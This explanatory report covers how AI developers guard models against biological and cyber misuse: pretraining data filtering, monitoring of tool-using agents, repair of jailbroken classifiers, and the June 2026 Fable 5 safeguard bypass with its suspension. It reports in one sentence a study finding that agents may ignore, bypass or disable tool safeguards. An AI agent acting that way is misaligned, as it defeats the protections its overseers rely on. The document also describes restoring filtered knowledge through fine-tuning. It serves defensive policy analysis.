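Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of an open-weight model by removing texts about hazardous biology from the data before training. Users cannot switch this safeguard off, although they may be able to train the model on the missing material.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well the effects of filtering last. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on filtered data, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training them further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this much better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Filtering did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found by a search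 tool.

By 2026, there was more reason to doubt that the protection would last. The Frontier Model Forum, citing GovAI's work on coding agents, warns that fine-tuning or modifying a model with the help of other tools may partly restore what filtering removed. It doesn't estimate how much knowledge would return. The warning is compatible with the 2025 result, because a model that resisted a fixed amount of training might not resist more. Coding agents could also do some of the technical work, so an attacker would need less skill.

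Filtering is also less flexible than a classifier. A company can loosen a classifier for a vaccine developer whose identity it has checked, but if the model never learned something, the company has to retrain it or supply the information some other way. So filtering makes most sense for information that few legitimate users need, and less sense for dual-use subjects such as virology.

### Agents with biological tools

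A model that lacks some biological knowledge can still use specialised software, such as tools that predict the effects of genetic changes or propose new designs. These tools often require considerable expertise, because users have to choose the right one, prepare the data and interpret the results. AI agents may take over much of this work. The Forum cites a June 2026 assessment from RAND, a research organisation, which found that agents could already perform initial tasks in choosing and operating several such tools.

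A classifier designed for conversations may miss hazards when an agent uses a tool, because the two often exchange code, data files and biological sequences instead of ordinary sentences. LatchBio's test of open-source guards suggests that small text classifiers are poorly equipped to recognise hazards in such data. A long task can also be harmful even if each step looks harmless on its own. The Forum therefore recommends separate monitoring for agents that covers their tool calls, the code they run, the data they open and how the steps fit together.

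Developers can build safeguards into individual tools, but these are unlikely to be enough on their own. The Forum cites a RAND study from July 2026 that suggests agents may ignore, bypass or disable such safeguards. Agents may also be able to recreate some functions of a restricted tool from published papers and open-source software. If so, a company that restricts access to its tool has less control over the capability than it seems.

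Many biological tools are freely available, and AI companies cannot monitor everyone who uses them, but they can monitor how their own agents use them. For higher-risk work, the Forum suggests access restrictions, extra authorisation, logging and human review. It also suggests giving vetted users access to the tools before opening them to everyone. Many tools only help scientists interpret data or check its quality, and do not need these controls.

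The Forum also recommends safeguards outside AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. In recent tests, improved screening software detected some dangerous sequences that AI had altered to look different. Screening matters most against attackers who use open-weight models, because it can still stop them after they have avoided every classifier.

### From a report to a repair

When someone gets past a running classifier, the developer can repair it. Repair usually starts with a report from a bounty participant, a government tester or the company's own staff. The developer has to confirm that the jailbreak works and judge how much harm it could do. It then retrains and retests the classifier before deploying the new version.

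More severe jailbreaks need more urgent repair. For the worst cybersecurity jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic plans to start temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. In June 2026, it announced a HackerOne programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

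In practice, as Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026, privately reported jailbreaks had taken longer to fix than it had hoped.

A privately reported jailbreak does little harm as long as only the tester and the company know about it, but an attacker may discover it independently. Suppose that this happens at an average rate of once every 200 days, an invented figure. If discoveries occur at random, the chance that an attacker finds the jailbreak before a repair that takes t days is

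1 − e^(−t / 200)

This is about 5% for a ten-day repair and about 36% for a 90-day repair. The delay also matters more if many people are searching for jailbreaks or have software to help them.

Fixing classifier weaknesses may now be a bigger bottleneck than finding them. In its safety policy, Anthropic set a goal of becoming better at finding jailbreaks internally than its bounty participants were collectively. The automated red-teaming results of October 2026 suggest that it has met this goal for its biology classifiers, at least on the bounty's questions. Software can find a weakness in a day or two, but developers still have to retrain the classifier and check that it lets harmless requests through.

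### The June 2026 suspension

The bypass of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards that Amazon researchers reported in June 2026 caused much more disruption than a repair would have. The model had identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code demonstrating how to exploit one. After learning of the report, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after their release. The order required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, the company suspended both models for everyone.

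Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls the order an escalation in the US use of export controls on AI models. It advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. Without such checks, an order aimed at some users can end access for all of them.

Anthropic considered the bypass minor, partly because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration code. The company concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work.

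The government's letters to Anthropic dealt more with the company's future conduct. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in June that the negotiations had produced "significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes Lutnick as writing that the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models".

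These positions are compatible. The government could have accepted that this bypass revealed little and still worried that researchers had got past the safeguards within days of launch, since the next bypass might reveal more. However, Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the government's own AI testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If Anthropic's report is accurate, the original safeguards were probably not weak overall, and the case for suspending the models looks less convincing. The order may have reflected caution about a new and very capable model more than concern about the harm this technique could do.

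The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic expected that in a very small share of cases the model might still give some information, but without enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also caused more false alarms for programmers, whose blocked requests went to Claude Opus 4.8.

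Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, with staff to help officials test them. It would report significant jailbreaks quickly and share the repaired safeguards for independent testing. This could help settle disputes about severity before a launch rather than after. Anthropic could suspend the models because it ran them on servers it controlled, but no company could have recalled an open-weight model this way.

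### The November 2026 release pause

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it accepted overly broad safeguards because waiting for better ones would have delayed the release by weeks or months. But in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would hold back the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the essay as a follow-up to one from September that called for a slowdown in AI development.

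The pause does not affect models that are already public, such as Fable 5.2, or those that Anthropic uses only internally. By July, the company had an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Better filters would not have prevented the contractor gap, because the filters were not running there.

Better filters on future public models could miss fewer attacks, raise fewer false alarms, or both. Doing both requires more accurate classifiers, which take people and time to develop. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams, but the classifiers still blocked many harmless requests.
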